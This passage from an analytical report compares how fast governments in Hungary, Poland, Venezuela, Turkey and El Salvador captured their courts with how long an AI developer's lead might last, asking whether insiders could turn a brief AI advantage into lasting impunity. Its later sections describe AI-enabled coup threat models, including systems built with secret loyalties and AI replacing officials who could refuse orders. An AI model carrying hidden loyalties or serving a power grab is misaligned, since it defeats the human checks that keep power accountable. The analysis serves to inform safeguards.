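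A government can therefore neutralize a court within hours if it has the votes to dismiss every judge and a police force that will let the replacements in. Bukele spent almost all of his 23 months waiting for an election. If the police had refused to let the new judges in, El Salvador might have had two rival sets of judges, much as Poland had rival claimants to three seats in 2015, in a dispute that lasted a year.

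### Undoing a capture

Hungary offers a more recent example of speed, under a government that says it is restoring democracy. Péter Magyar's two-thirds majority, elected in April 2026, cut short the terms of several constitutional judges and elected the first replacement on 27 July. It also removed the country's president. Orbán's majority, elected in April 2010, had elected its first constitutional judge on 23 July that year, but to a seat that was already vacant.

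Benaidja and Bakchiche had argued, even after Orbán's defeat, that his system would be very hard to dismantle because his successor would need a supermajority, which they thought "extremely unlikely". They overlooked that Orbán's own electoral reforms favoured whichever party came first. The reforms had given Fidesz 66.8 per cent of the seats for 44.5 per cent of the vote in 2014, and they would also favour a challenger who overtook it.

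The case for acting quickly rests on how the judges got their seats. Fidesz had chosen them for twelve-year terms, most of them without needing anyone else's consent, so those elected in 2025 could have stayed until 2037. If Magyar had waited, judges chosen by Fidesz could have blocked his government's reforms for several elections. On this view, the judges' fixed terms deserve less respect than usual because they protect Fidesz's capture of the court.

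Critics can reply that a majority is once again removing judges it does not want. Orbán's parliament cut short András Baka's term as a court president. Baka is now president of Hungary, and its current parliament has done the same to other judges. Versteeg (2026), in *Judicial Independence and Court-Curbing*, suggests asking whether a court can still constrain politicians when it matters most without retaliation. If every new two-thirds majority replaces the constitutional judges, no judge can safely rule against such a majority.

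How successors are chosen matters more than the removals. If Magyar's majority requires the opposition's consent for new judges, it gives up the power Orbán used. If it keeps choosing them alone, the court will count as captured at its eighth appointment, by the same test that dates Orbán's capture to April 2013, whatever the government intends. The voting records Sheets studied are a good reason to restore the consent rule.

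Poland's new government has moved much more slowly. Donald Tusk took office in December 2023 with a majority too small to amend the constitution or override a presidential veto, and PiS has backed both presidents since then, Duda and Karol Nawrocki. Tusk's coalition could not replace the Tribunal's judges, so it stopped recognising them. Benaidja and Bakchiche report that the Sejm passed a resolution against the Tribunal's legitimacy in March 2024, and that in December the cabinet decided not to publish or carry out the Tribunal's rulings. Prime Minister Szydło had also refused to publish Tribunal judgments in 2016. Tusk's government has the better argument, since some of the Tribunal's members hold seats that belonged to others, but its approach has left Poland without a working constitutional court.

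Judges appointed through the politicised National Council of the Judiciary also continued to decide cases in the Supreme Court and lower courts. Adam Bodnar was replaced as justice minister in 2025, partly because of frustration at the lack of progress.

V-Dem's scores for Poland are better than this record suggests. Nord and colleagues find that the country's liberal democracy index rose by 0.228 between 2022 and 2025 but remained below its 2015 level. They also list Poland among the countries where high court independence clearly improved, by at least half a point on the 0 to 4 scale. Like the recovery in Poland's judicial constraints index, this probably reflects the change of government more than any change of judges.

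Both restorations depended on votes, as the captures had. Tusk had a simple majority, as PiS did, but he had no early vacancies to fill and no friendly president.

### The speed of decline in the United States

Nord and colleagues report that the United States' liberal democracy index fell by 24 per cent in 2025, the first year of Donald Trump's second term, and that its world rank dropped from 20th to 51st. In an interview on 17 March 2026, quoted in Verfassungsblog's *Losing Liberal Democracy* (2026), V-Dem's founder Staffan Lindberg said that Trump had done in one year what took Orbán about four, Aleksandar Vučić in Serbia eight, and Erdoğan and India's Narendra Modi about ten.

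The index measures liberal democracy as a whole, and courts contributed little to the American fall. The score for legislative constraints, which reflects how well Congress checks the president, dropped from 0.86 to 0.61, while the score for judicial constraints dropped only from 0.90 to 0.84. By these scores, Congress gave way quickly and the courts remained fairly independent. The Supreme Court has often sided with Trump, for example by stopping lower courts from blocking his policies nationwide, but it also struck down his tariffs. He then imposed a new 10 per cent tariff under a different law.

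The comparison also depends on the starting year. The index fell from 0.79 in 2023 to 0.57 in 2025, but 0.04 of that fall came in 2024, before Trump returned to office. Nord and colleagues include the 2024 drop when they plot the American decline alongside those of Hungary, India, Russia, Serbia and Turkey. The American fall is 0.22 over two years if counted from 2023, or 0.18 over one year if counted from 2024.

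Venezuela is missing from their comparison, and its case weakens the claim that the American speed is unprecedented in modern history. Its liberal democracy index fell by 0.28 in the two years after 1998. The Venezuelan and American scores may come from different editions of the dataset, so the exact gap is uncertain, but the decline in Chávez's first two years looks at least as fast. Even so, he did not gain effective control of the full Supreme Tribunal until December 2004, so a rapid fall in the general index does not mean that the government already controls the high court.

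### The attempts that failed

This report includes the four main cases because the capture succeeded in each, which distorts any estimate of speed. The figures show how long successful captures took, but they cannot show how likely an attempt is to succeed or how long a government starting today should expect to need.

Two of the four governments, Poland's and Hungary's, gained effective control within three years. If four other governments made similar attempts and failed, the success rate within three years would be two in eight instead of two in four, though none of the dates in the table would change.

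Franklin Roosevelt, for example, failed to enlarge the US Supreme Court. In Israel, the government has tried to change how judges are appointed and to limit their power to review laws. Versteeg reports that the courts have so far pushed back successfully, although the struggle continues. She also describes American states where legislators needed several tries. Arizona's legislature rejected plans to enlarge the state's supreme court in 2011 and 2015 before passing one in 2016. Georgia's legislature first considered an enlargement in 2006 and completed one ten years later. Counting only from the successful bill would make both changes appear to have taken a few months.

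Slow attempts are especially likely to drop out of the record. Turkey's 166-month capture is on record only because the AKP kept winning elections. A government that needed fourteen years but lost office after eight would be recorded as a failure or not recorded at all. Completed captures therefore tend to look faster than attempts in general.

A list of captures could also be biased in the other direction, because it would omit courts that gave in at the first threat and so never lost a seat or a power. Those courts may have surrendered faster than any on the list. Some scholars have suggested that open attacks on courts should be rare because judges avoid provoking them. Versteeg doubts that judges can do much to protect themselves once a determined majority turns against them, and thinks they have a better chance if they earn wide support beforehand.

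El Salvador is on the list because it was fast, so it is a poor guide to the typical case. But it does show that a government can replace its constitutional judges in one night. How many governments could do the same depends on how many control the necessary votes and the police. In the four main cases, no government had both the power and the will to dismiss the whole high court on its first day.

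## How long might an AI advantage last?

The developer of the best AI model has a lead over rival developers and over everyone who has to rely on models that are free to download. Most recent estimates of these leads fall between a few weeks and seven months. A developer could stay ahead for much longer if its AI sped up its research and rivals could not keep pace. There is good evidence that AI is speeding up research, but not that any one developer is increasing its lead.

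### One developer's lead over its rivals

The research organisation Epoch AI gives each model a single score on its Capabilities Index, which combines more than 50 benchmarks, or standard tests. Most models have results for only some of these tests, and some tests are much harder than others. Epoch therefore estimates each test's difficulty and each model's ability together, much as V-Dem does with experts' personal standards and courts' independence. GPT-5, which the American company OpenAI released in August 2025, scores 150, and the best model of June 2026 scored about 161.

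OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for 352 days from March 2023, until Claude 3 Opus, from its American rival Anthropic, overtook it. Between then and June 2026, 17 models held the top place, each for less than 100 days and for a median of about seven weeks. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* notes that this can mean either that GPT-4 was unusually far ahead or that competition has become much fiercer. Both explanations are probably true.

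The seven-week figure understates how long a company stays in front, because Epoch counts each model separately and a company's new model often overtakes its old one. OpenAI's o1-mini took the lead on 12 September 2024 and lost it 96 days later to OpenAI's o1, which led for another 98 days, so the company was ahead for at least 194 days. By the scores Epoch lists, OpenAI led again from 10 June 2025 until Google's Gemini 3 Pro passed it on 18 November. OpenAI was back in front 23 days later and was still there in mid-June 2026. Even since GPT-4's long lead ended, a company has been able to stay at the top for about six months.

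But the margins were sometimes tiny. In June 2026 OpenAI's best model scored 161.29 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 161.00, while each score's uncertainty interval was more than ten points wide. Epoch AI treats any increase as a change of leader, but a company that leads by a third of a point can do almost nothing its closest rival can't. The index also leaves out models without enough public test results, so a company could be further ahead or behind than its score suggests.

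For a government, the rivals that matter may be other countries. According to Epoch AI, every model to lead the index since 2023 came from the United States. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months.

### The lead over everyone else

Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so anyone with suitable computers can run a copy. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and decides who may use the model and for what. The time open-weight models take to catch up with closed ones is therefore a rough measure of how long a closed model's owner can do things that the public cannot.

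Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 how far open-weight models lag behind the leading model. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, they took the best open-weight model available and looked for the most recent date on which the leading model had not been significantly better. The average gap was four months. When they counted an open-weight model as having caught up only if its score was strictly higher, the gap was six months. A similar study in October 2025 found an average of three months.

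Edwards and Emberson also measured the gap in index points, and it averaged eight. The top score rose at about 16 points a year between GPT-5 in August 2025 and OpenAI's leading model in April 2026, so eight points amount to about six months of progress, which agrees better with the stricter test.

The real gap may be larger still. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers tune them more aggressively to the public tests. On a furniture assembly test listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, they trailed closed models by about seven months.

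In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed models at hacking. The lag had been six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The four-month figure comes from 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a program. GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model from June 2026, did about as well on them as the best closed models from that February.

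The higher figure comes from simulated attacks on whole networks. One has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as a closed model released nearly seven months earlier. AISI gives this result less weight because it has fewer networks than short tasks. It also warns that open-weight models may not soon repeat the large jump that two closed models made in April 2026. The Decoder reports that in a later test by AISI and its American counterpart, a newer Chinese open-weight model, Kimi K3, beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin.

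These lags are counted from a closed model's release, but its developer's staff can use it earlier. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that METR, an independent group that assesses AI risk, investigated Anthropic and saw test scores for three internal models that were better than anything the public had seen. There is little public evidence on how long such models stay internal. If a company used a model privately for three months and open-weight models matched it four to seven months after release, the company's insiders would be seven to ten months ahead of people with only open-weight models.

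### How a lead could widen

So far, the gaps have closed because the followers kept improving at roughly the leader's pace. Some argue that a leader could break this pattern through a software intelligence explosion. In two 2025 papers, the research group Forethought examined whether automating AI research would cause such an explosion and how fast and large it would be.

The argument begins with better training methods, which produce more capable models from the same chips. If such a model can do AI research, it can help find the next improvement, which produces a model that is better still at research. New chip factories take years to build, but better software can run on existing chips. If each improvement makes the next one come sooner, progress accelerates without any more people or chips.

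The main objection is that ideas become harder to find. In agriculture, semiconductors and other industries, researchers have needed more and more effort to keep progress steady. So automating research is enough only if the extra research that better AI provides outweighs the growing difficulty of each new discovery.

A leader that speeds up extends its lead only if its rivals do not speed up as well. Suppose that two developers each gain 16 index points a year and one is four points, or three months, behind. If both double their pace, the four-point lead shrinks from three months to six weeks. If only the leader doubles its pace, the gap after a year is 20 points, and the follower would need 15 months at its old pace to reach the level the leader has reached by then.

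### Is the feedback strong enough?

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out when progress would keep accelerating by itself. They multiply three quantities:

- *r*, the return to research, which is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort
- *e*, the proportional increase in research effort from one extra point on Epoch's index
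- *c*, the number of index points gained for each proportional increase in efficiency

Acceleration sustains itself if *r* × *e* × *c* is greater than 1. Algorithmic efficiency, which rises as it takes less computing to train a model to a given standard, triples every year by one estimate. Research staff and the computing used for experiments have also been growing about threefold a year, so *r* is about 1. In Epoch's data, *c* is about 6.5, so *e* must be greater than 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15. Each extra index point therefore has to make research at least about 15 per cent more productive.

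Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual figure by comparing Anthropic's best model of February 2025 with a model from May 2026 that scores 16 points higher. At the start of that period, it was unclear whether AI made engineers any faster. By 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that it made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain spread evenly over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point, well below the threshold. The true figure is probably lower, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them and because research needs more than labour.

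This is the best available evidence that AI progress was not yet feeding on itself, but it is weak. The paper also cites an estimate that efficiency improves tenfold a year when every stage of development is counted. If that figure is used and nothing else changes, *r* rises to about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7 per cent, below the 9 per cent observed. The average may also hide a recent rise. If productivity doubled over just the last four of the 16 points, the recent gain was about 19 per cent a point. But OpenAI has greatly increased the computing it devotes to AI coding agents, so research effort may now be growing more than threefold a year, which would lower *r* and raise the threshold. In a note for METR (2026), two of the paper's authors call the calibration very loose and say they cannot rule out a long, rapid acceleration.

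The calculation also leaves out the fact that better AI earns more revenue, which pays for more chips. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) includes this effect. In its simulation, automating all software research and 5 per cent of research in other fields leads to explosive growth within six years. But software research is not fully automated yet, and six years would give rivals plenty of time to respond.

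Acceleration can also stop. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half the computing, and AI can improve only one. Even if AI cut that process's computing to zero, training would still use half as much as before, so efficiency could only double. Cunningham and colleagues call such a burst a growth spurt. Shortages of data or of chips for experiments could have the same effect. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* predicts that such friction will keep progress closer to linear, because adding more agents and computing to a problem produces more waste and repetition.

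### What the developers' own records show

METR's investigation of Anthropic, published in November 2026, is newer than these calculations and uses much better data. METR spent 11 weeks examining internal test scores and training data and interviewing staff. It concluded that Anthropic's AI was improving about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the comparison period as March 2024 to October 2025. METR attributed about 80 per cent of the speed-up to Anthropic using its own AI in research, but Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind that figure, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgement.

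Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI closely, writes that a simple extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops its successors without human help, less than a year away. The evidence that 80,000 Hours describes does not require that conclusion, because it shows a single speedup, around October 2025, when Anthropic's line of test scores became about twice as steep. If each advance sped up the next, progress would keep getting faster. METR did not find any bottleneck that would prevent this, which is a good reason to keep measuring.

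According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, the share of OpenAI's own research tasks that its agents completed alone rose between March and October 2026 from 23 to 46 per cent for tasks that would take a person two to four hours. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 per cent. The agents succeeded in 79 per cent of attempts to monitor a training run but only 35 per cent of attempts to launch one. AISI's *Technical primer* noted in November 2026 that people still set the research priorities and judge which results to pursue.

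At least two leading developers are automating their research, so it currently looks more likely that developers will speed up together than that one will leave the rest behind. Between 2025 and 2026, open-weight models fell slightly further behind on Epoch's index but caught up somewhat on AISI's hacking tests. Neither measure would show a lead that a company kept secret.

### Why a lead on tests is not a lead in power

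Benchmarks mostly consist of tasks with easily checked answers, such as mathematics and programming. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish these narrow abilities from the broader ones that much of the economy needs, and they think the narrow ones are more likely to accelerate first. They also cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom saw no effect of AI on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years, even though models improved greatly in that time.

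The owner of a weaker model can also make up some of the difference by running more copies on more chips. Cunningham and colleagues estimate from older data that one index point is worth roughly 16 to 35 per cent more computing. By that estimate, a model eight points behind could do as much work with between three and eleven times the computing. This would not help with a task that the weaker model cannot do at all, but a government with large data centres could offset a modest lead in many kinds of work.

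Military power is even harder to infer from a benchmark score. AISI's simulated networks have no active defenders, and an attacker isn't penalized for setting off alarms. A real ministry or army would notice some attacks and respond. Political power also depends on people, and no benchmark measures whether the police will obey. On the night El Salvador's assembly replaced its constitutional judges, the police decided who could enter the court.

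A small lead on tests could still matter a great deal if it includes one decisive ability, such as breaking into systems that no other model can. Cunningham and colleagues warn that small differences in technical skill could become large differences in power, and that political elites might use a temporary surge in power to capture institutions. No one has published a measurement of how large a lead this would require.

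### Plausible windows

The last four rows of the table are conjecture. The first adds an assumed three months of private use to AISI's measured lag. The next two apply METR's range for Anthropic's speed-up to the example of two developers who start three months apart. If only the leader speeds up, by a factor *m*, the follower is 3 + 12 × (*m* − 1) months behind after a year.

| Lead | Length | Status |
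|---|---|---|
| One model over all others | About 7 weeks (median), 352 days at most | Measured |
| One company over all others | Almost a year at most (OpenAI with GPT-4), and about 5 to 6 months in the three longest spells since | Calculated from Epoch's scores, often with tiny margins |
| United States over China | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 | Measured |
| Closed models over open-weight ones, in general | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test | Measured |
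| Closed models over open-weight ones, in hacking | 4 to 7 months | Measured for two open-weight models |
| Insiders over people with only open-weight models | 7 to 10 months | Conjecture |
| A leader that speeds up for a year while its rival does not | 7 to 27 months | Conjecture |
| A leader whose rival speeds up equally | About 1 to 2 months | Conjecture |
| A leader with self-sustaining acceleration and no rival that matches it | No clear upper limit | Conjecture |

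## Could courts be captured within that window?

A group that starts from nothing probably could not capture the courts before its AI lead ends. None of the four main governments had effective control of its high court within a year of taking office, and most estimates of an AI lead are shorter than that. But insiders who want to escape punishment have until a court convicts them, which may be years after their lead has ended. They may also be allied with a government that began capturing the courts long before.

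### The argument

The argument that a temporary AI advantage could bring lasting impunity has four premises:

1. A few insiders gain an AI advantage and use it to commit serious crimes, for example to take or keep political power.
2. The advantage lasts for a limited time.
3. In that time the insiders or their allies can finish capturing the courts that would try them.
4. The courts stay captured after the advantage has gone.

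If all four are true, the prospect of a trial gives the insiders no reason to obey the law.

The fourth premise is only partly right, because capturing a court protects those who did it until their opponents win enough votes to undo it. PiS's judges kept control of Poland's Constitutional Tribunal after the party lost power in 2023, but Hungary's new parliament began replacing constitutional judges within months of Fidesz's defeat in 2026.

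### Windows of 2, 4, 12 and 24 months

The historical record is most useful for testing the third premise. This table measures time from the day each government took office. Each row lists the main steps the government completed after the previous window ended.

| Window | Hungary | Poland | Venezuela | Turkey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | Power to nominate constitutional judges alone, first two judges, new head of the audit office | Five judges elected to the Tribunal, law slowing its work, new head of public television | None | None |
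| 4 months | New election commission | Prosecutor general merged with the justice minister, Tribunal judgment left unpublished | Referendum on a Constituent Assembly | None |
| 12 months | Media Council, limits on the Constitutional Court's powers, chief prosecutor | No further step that gave control of a court | Supreme Court replaced | None |
| 24 months | Seven of fifteen constitutional judges, removal of the Supreme Court's president | Effective control of the Tribunal, power to replace the presidents of ordinary courts | New prosecutor and ombudsman, justices chosen again | None |

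Only PiS in Poland and Bukele in El Salvador had effective control of their constitutional courts within 24 months. Bukele took the Constitutional Chamber and the attorney general's office in one night, exactly 23 months into his presidency. In Venezuela, Chávez's allies had appointed an entirely new Supreme Tribunal within 12 months, but in 2002 it refused to try the officers accused of overthrowing him. In Turkey, the AKP waited 57 months just for a president who would appoint judges it liked.

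Poland's government paralysed a court in four months. But this does little to protect someone who fears a trial, because the judges are still independent and a later government can start obeying them again.

The table is less reassuring if an AI advantage begins after a government has already spent time in office, because the last stage of a capture was often much shorter than the whole. In Hungary, the seventh and eighth reliable government votes joined the Constitutional Court less than six weeks apart. In Poland, PiS passed its final laws on the Constitutional Tribunal only weeks before its candidate became the Tribunal's president. Turkey's Constitutional Court retreated less than three months after the coup attempt. Venezuela's government took seven months to enlarge the Supreme Tribunal and fill the new seats. These last stages were quick because the governments already had the votes,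 the vacancies or the judicial council they needed. A four-month AI advantage is therefore more dangerous when held by a government in its third or fourth year of attacking the courts than by a newly elected one.

### The time until a judgment

The third premise is stronger than necessary, because the insiders only need their side to control the courts when the final judgment is due. Serious cases against powerful people move slowly. Brazil's Supreme Court convicted former president Jair Bolsonaro of an attempted coup in September 2025, 32 months after his supporters stormed government buildings in the capital, even though the court held the trial itself without waiting for lower courts.

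Suppose an AI advantage lasts *W* months, prosecutors take another *d* months to bring charges, and the trial and appeals take *p* months. The final judgment then comes in month *W* + *d* + *p*. Capture that takes *C* months from the start of the window can protect the insiders if *C* is less than that sum, even if *C* is much greater than *W*.

The prosecution times below are invented, while the capture times come from the historical cases.

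| | Slow prosecution | Fast prosecution |
|---|---|---|
| The AI advantage ends | Month 4 | Month 4 |
| Prosecutors bring charges | Month 10 | Month 5 |
| Final judgment | Month 40 | Month 17 |
| Capture takes 13 months, as in Poland | 27 months before judgment | 4 months before judgment |
| Capture takes 34 months, as in Hungary | 6 months before judgment | 17 months after judgment |
| Capture takes 70 months, as in Venezuela | 30 months after judgment | 53 months after judgment |

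Capturing the courts at Hungary's pace would protect the insiders from a slow prosecution but not from a faster one. The capture would finish 30 months after their AI advantage had ended, so the insiders or their allies would have to keep passing laws and appointing judges during that time without any special AI. To do that, they would need to have gained political power that outlasted the advantage.

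The example assumes that the high court decides criminal cases, which is often wrong. In Poland, criminal appeals go to the Supreme Court rather than the Constitutional Tribunal, and PiS took far longer to gain influence over the Supreme Court. Hungary's Constitutional Court would be more useful to a defendant because it can overturn other courts' judgments. Even a favourable ruling may not last. The Venezuelan officers who escaped trial in 2002 faced new proceedings in 2005, after the government had changed the membership of Venezuela's Supreme Tribunal.

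A trial also requires a prosecutor, and governments captured prosecutors much sooner than courts. PiS did so in three months and Orbán in six. In Turkey, Erdoğan's government ended the 2013 corruption investigations by removing or reassigning prosecutors, nearly three years before it had effective control of the Constitutional Court.

In the United States, home of every model that has led Epoch AI's index since 2023, insiders allied with the president might not need to capture courts or regulators. The president can pardon federal crimes even before a trial and oversees the Justice Department, which prosecutes them. Prosecutors must bring most federal charges within five years, only a year longer than a presidential term. For these insiders, the third premise therefore matters much less than who wins the next election, although state prosecutors could still act under state law, where a presidential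 pardon has no effect.

### When insiders have a government on their side

The four governments could appoint judges, pass statutes and give orders to officials because they had won elections. The executives of an AI company can do none of this, however good their models are. They could capture the courts only through people in public office or by some kind of force.

If they do ally with a government, the historical cases apply fairly well, and AI might speed up the government's work. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), written by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar and published by the research group Forethought, argues that exclusive access to advanced AI would help with political strategy, propaganda and "identifying legal vulnerabilities in constitutional safeguards" (quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, 2025).

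These governments seldom lacked legal ingenuity. PiS passed six laws on the Tribunal in about a year, and Fidesz could reintroduce a tax the same day it was annulled. Better drafting would have saved them a few weeks at most.

AI could make more difference where a government lacked people it could trust. Orbán never controlled Hungary's many ordinary judges as he did the fifteen on the Constitutional Court. A government that could use AI to examine every judge's decisions might tighten its hold on the lower courts. It might also rely less on allies who could later break away, as Miquilena did in Venezuela and the Gülen movement did in Turkey. These effects of AI are speculative, but divisions among allies delayed the governments in those two countries more than any shortage of legal ideas did.

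Propaganda could help a friendly party win the seats it lacks. *The Closing Window* (2026), which examines how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, warns that companies may use their own systems to build public support for further development. It mentions one case where an AI company apparently funded an AI-generated news site that attacked the company's critics. Helping a party win a two-thirds majority would be far more ambitious, and the party would still have to wait for the next election.

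### When insiders act alone

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes a hypothetical executive who, with a few trusted researchers, gets unrestricted access to the company's next AI system. Without proper oversight, they begin using it to gather power for themselves. In one of the scenarios Hadshar set out for 80,000 Hours, a single company's AI pulls far ahead of everyone else's, and the company's executives come to dominate the United States and eventually the world.

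The record of judicial capture offers little evidence about such a group. Davidson distinguishes three routes to power in an interview summarised by Wiblin (2025), *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group to seize power*. Plotters might turn the existing armed forces against the state, a private group might build its own armed forces, or elected leaders might use AI to dismantle checks and balances. Only the elected leaders would follow a path like Orbán's or Chávez's. Plotters using either military route would confront the courts after they had won, if at all.

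Hacking ability would not help a leader capture the courts. *Mythos and AI-enabled coups*, a forum post about Anthropic's powerful Claude Mythos model, argues that such models reduce the number of people needed to cause targeted disruption, which makes some kinds of coup more plausible. That seems right about disruption, but shutting down a court's computers would not put a loyal judge on its bench, and the judges already there would have good reason to rule against the attackers.

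Companies have held state-like power before. Gautam Mukunda's *AI компаниите се борят за властта на правителствата*, the Bulgarian version of a Bloomberg column, compares AI companies with the British East India Company. That company collected taxes, ran courts and had an army of about 260,000, roughly twice the size of Britain's. In the 1770s, almost a quarter of the House of Commons held its shares or took its money. After the Indian uprising of 1857, Britain nationalised the company and took over its army.

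The comparison offers evidence for both sides. The East India Company had more soldiers than the British state and still lost to it, but by then the company had ruled much of India for about a century. It also gained its hold over Parliament partly by buying influence, which AI companies can do too. Mukunda reports that AI billionaires spent more than $29 million on a single Democratic primary for a New York congressional seat. However, they backed different candidates, so rivalry between companies limited what any one of them could gain.

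### Replacing people who could refuse

Rulers have always needed soldiers to follow orders and officials to carry out decisions. If enough of them refuse, the ruler loses power. *AI-Enabled Coups* argues that advanced AI could weaken this check in three ways. Leaders could replace human staff with AI systems loyal only to them. People at an AI developer could build secret loyalties into systems that others then adopt. And a few people could have exclusive access to AI abilities such as very strong planning or hacking. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) likewise lists loyal automated armies and bureaucracies among the ways AI could concentrate power.

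In El Salvador, the replacement judges got into their offices because the police escorted them, and the officers could have refused. If machines controlled by the president had guarded the building instead, there would have been no officers whom anyone could have persuaded to refuse.

But the need for human cooperation can also help the government. Poland's Tribunal was paralysed partly because the president and the prime minister would not perform routine duties. Automating such duties could help courts, but that depends on whose instructions the systems follow when the government and the judges disagree.

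Several of the safeguards in *AI-Enabled Coups* address this point. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want developers to adopt and enforce rules against using AI to seize power, check their systems for hidden loyalties, and share their most capable models with several independent parties. They also want governments to set principles for their own use of advanced AI, oversee the leading developers more closely, and buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier.

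In a December 2025 interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, Hadshar said she would like several branches of government to have the best AI systems. She also doubts that checks and balances designed for human speed will work when the other side acts at AI speed.

The judges in these cases rarely lost because they were too slow. El Salvador's dismissed judges declared their removal unconstitutional within about half an hour, and Turkey's Constitutional Court ruled against the Twitter ban within two weeks. Better AI would help judges with complicated evidence and backlogs, and might shorten the prosecution time in the example above, but it would not have got the Salvadoran judges past the police. The most valuable safeguard for courts is probably a rule that any AI used by police and officials must obey binding judgments, with enough outside scrutiny to show that it does.

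### Terms, elections and votes

AI can greatly speed up paperwork, but it can't make a judge's term end sooner or bring forward an election or referendum. Poland's PiS had to wait for a court president's term to end, El Salvador's Bukele for an election, and Turkey's AKP for a referendum.

These waits exist because enough people treat the rules as binding. A group that openly breaks the rules, as Chávez's Constituent Assembly did, can avoid some of the delay. It then needs votes or force to get others to comply with its decision, and AI doesn't directly supply either.

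Delay also matters more to people whose power is temporary. Orbán did not need to create two extra court seats right away because he expected to remain in office. Insiders whose advantage lasts four months have to look for a government that already has the votes it needs, unless an election or a retirement falls within that period.

### If rulings can be ignored

The most serious challenge to this comparison is that a large enough AI advantage would make capturing courts unnecessary, so whoever held it would have no reason to spend 34 months filling a constitutional court. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* argues that whoever controlled a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, could subvert any political or military authority and would be insulated from checks and balances. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, similarly told Burg and Jekielek (2026),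 in *The Few Dominating AI Could Wield Insane Concentration Of Power, Researcher Warns*, that whoever controls an "army of superintelligences" would in effect control the country.

That objection is sound if the advantage lasts. If it is temporary, the ruling, the judges and the evidence will all still be there when it ends, and whoever ignored the ruling will also have committed the offence of defying the court. People whose power is temporary therefore have a reason to capture the courts, because they will need protection afterwards.

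The original argument requires an AI advantage that is both temporary and strong enough to override every institution, and these requirements are hard to meet together. An advantage that strong may not be temporary, while one that rivals match within months would be shorter than capture has historically taken without prior groundwork. The dangerous cases are in between, where people use a brief lead to gain something lasting.

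*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes how countries or companies at the frontier could turn a temporary advantage into permanent dominance by seizing sources of power that nobody has yet exploited. A lead can also become more important without getting longer. Suppose two economies follow the same accelerating path three months apart, and that the size of each is 1 divided by the months it has left before growth becomes explosive. When the leader has 12 months left, the follower has 15, so the leader is 15 ÷ 12 = 1.25 times as large. When the leader has one month left, the follower has four, so the leader is four times as large. Real growth would hit limits before it became infinite, but the example shows why the length of a lead doesn't fully measure what its holder can do.

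No evidence from 2026 establishes how large a lead its holder would need to safely ignore courts. Turkey's experience suggests that a government can defy some judgments for years without superintelligence, as long as other courts and the police cooperate. Insiders without that support would need AI to replace all of it, which nobody has shown AI can do.

### If haste provokes resistance

Moving faster than Orbán also risks losing the main benefit of autocratic legalism, that few people notice it in time. This happened to PiS in July 2017, when President Duda vetoed two of its court bills after large street protests. AI insiders would probably face more suspicion than an elected party, since nobody voted for them.

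*AI companies plot “the day after”* (2026), an Axios report republished by Ya Libnan, describes executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers privately working through scenarios for a public and political revolt after an AI catastrophe, most likely a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, power or water. Many industry insiders told Axios that they expect a major event within six to twelve months. OpenAI says its exercises cover a range of possibilities and do not treat any as inevitable. The report concerns a backlash against unsafe AI, so it bears only indirectly on courts, but a company blamed for a blackout would have trouble finding politicians willing to help it pack a court.

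Past resistance delayed governments less than one might hope. Duda's vetoes held up the Polish laws for about five months, after which he signed revised versions. Foreign governments and the UN criticised El Salvador within days, but the new judges stayed. A five-month delay would still outlast a four-month AI window, so resistance that only slows an elected government might defeat insiders with a short lead.

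The insiders' best response is secrecy. If widely used AI systems had secret loyalties built in, opponents would have nothing to protest until late, which is why *AI-Enabled Coups* emphasizes audits so heavily. Secrecy is less useful for capturing the courts, because new judges have to take their seats in public and a law has to be published before anyone can enforce it.

A disaster could also make rapid action seem reasonable. A Democratic congressional aide quoted in Ya Libnan pointed to cooperation between the parties during the pandemic and the 2008 financial crisis. Congress might use such unity to restrain AI companies, but a government could equally ask for emergency powers and use them against judges, as Erdoğan did after the 2016 coup attempt.
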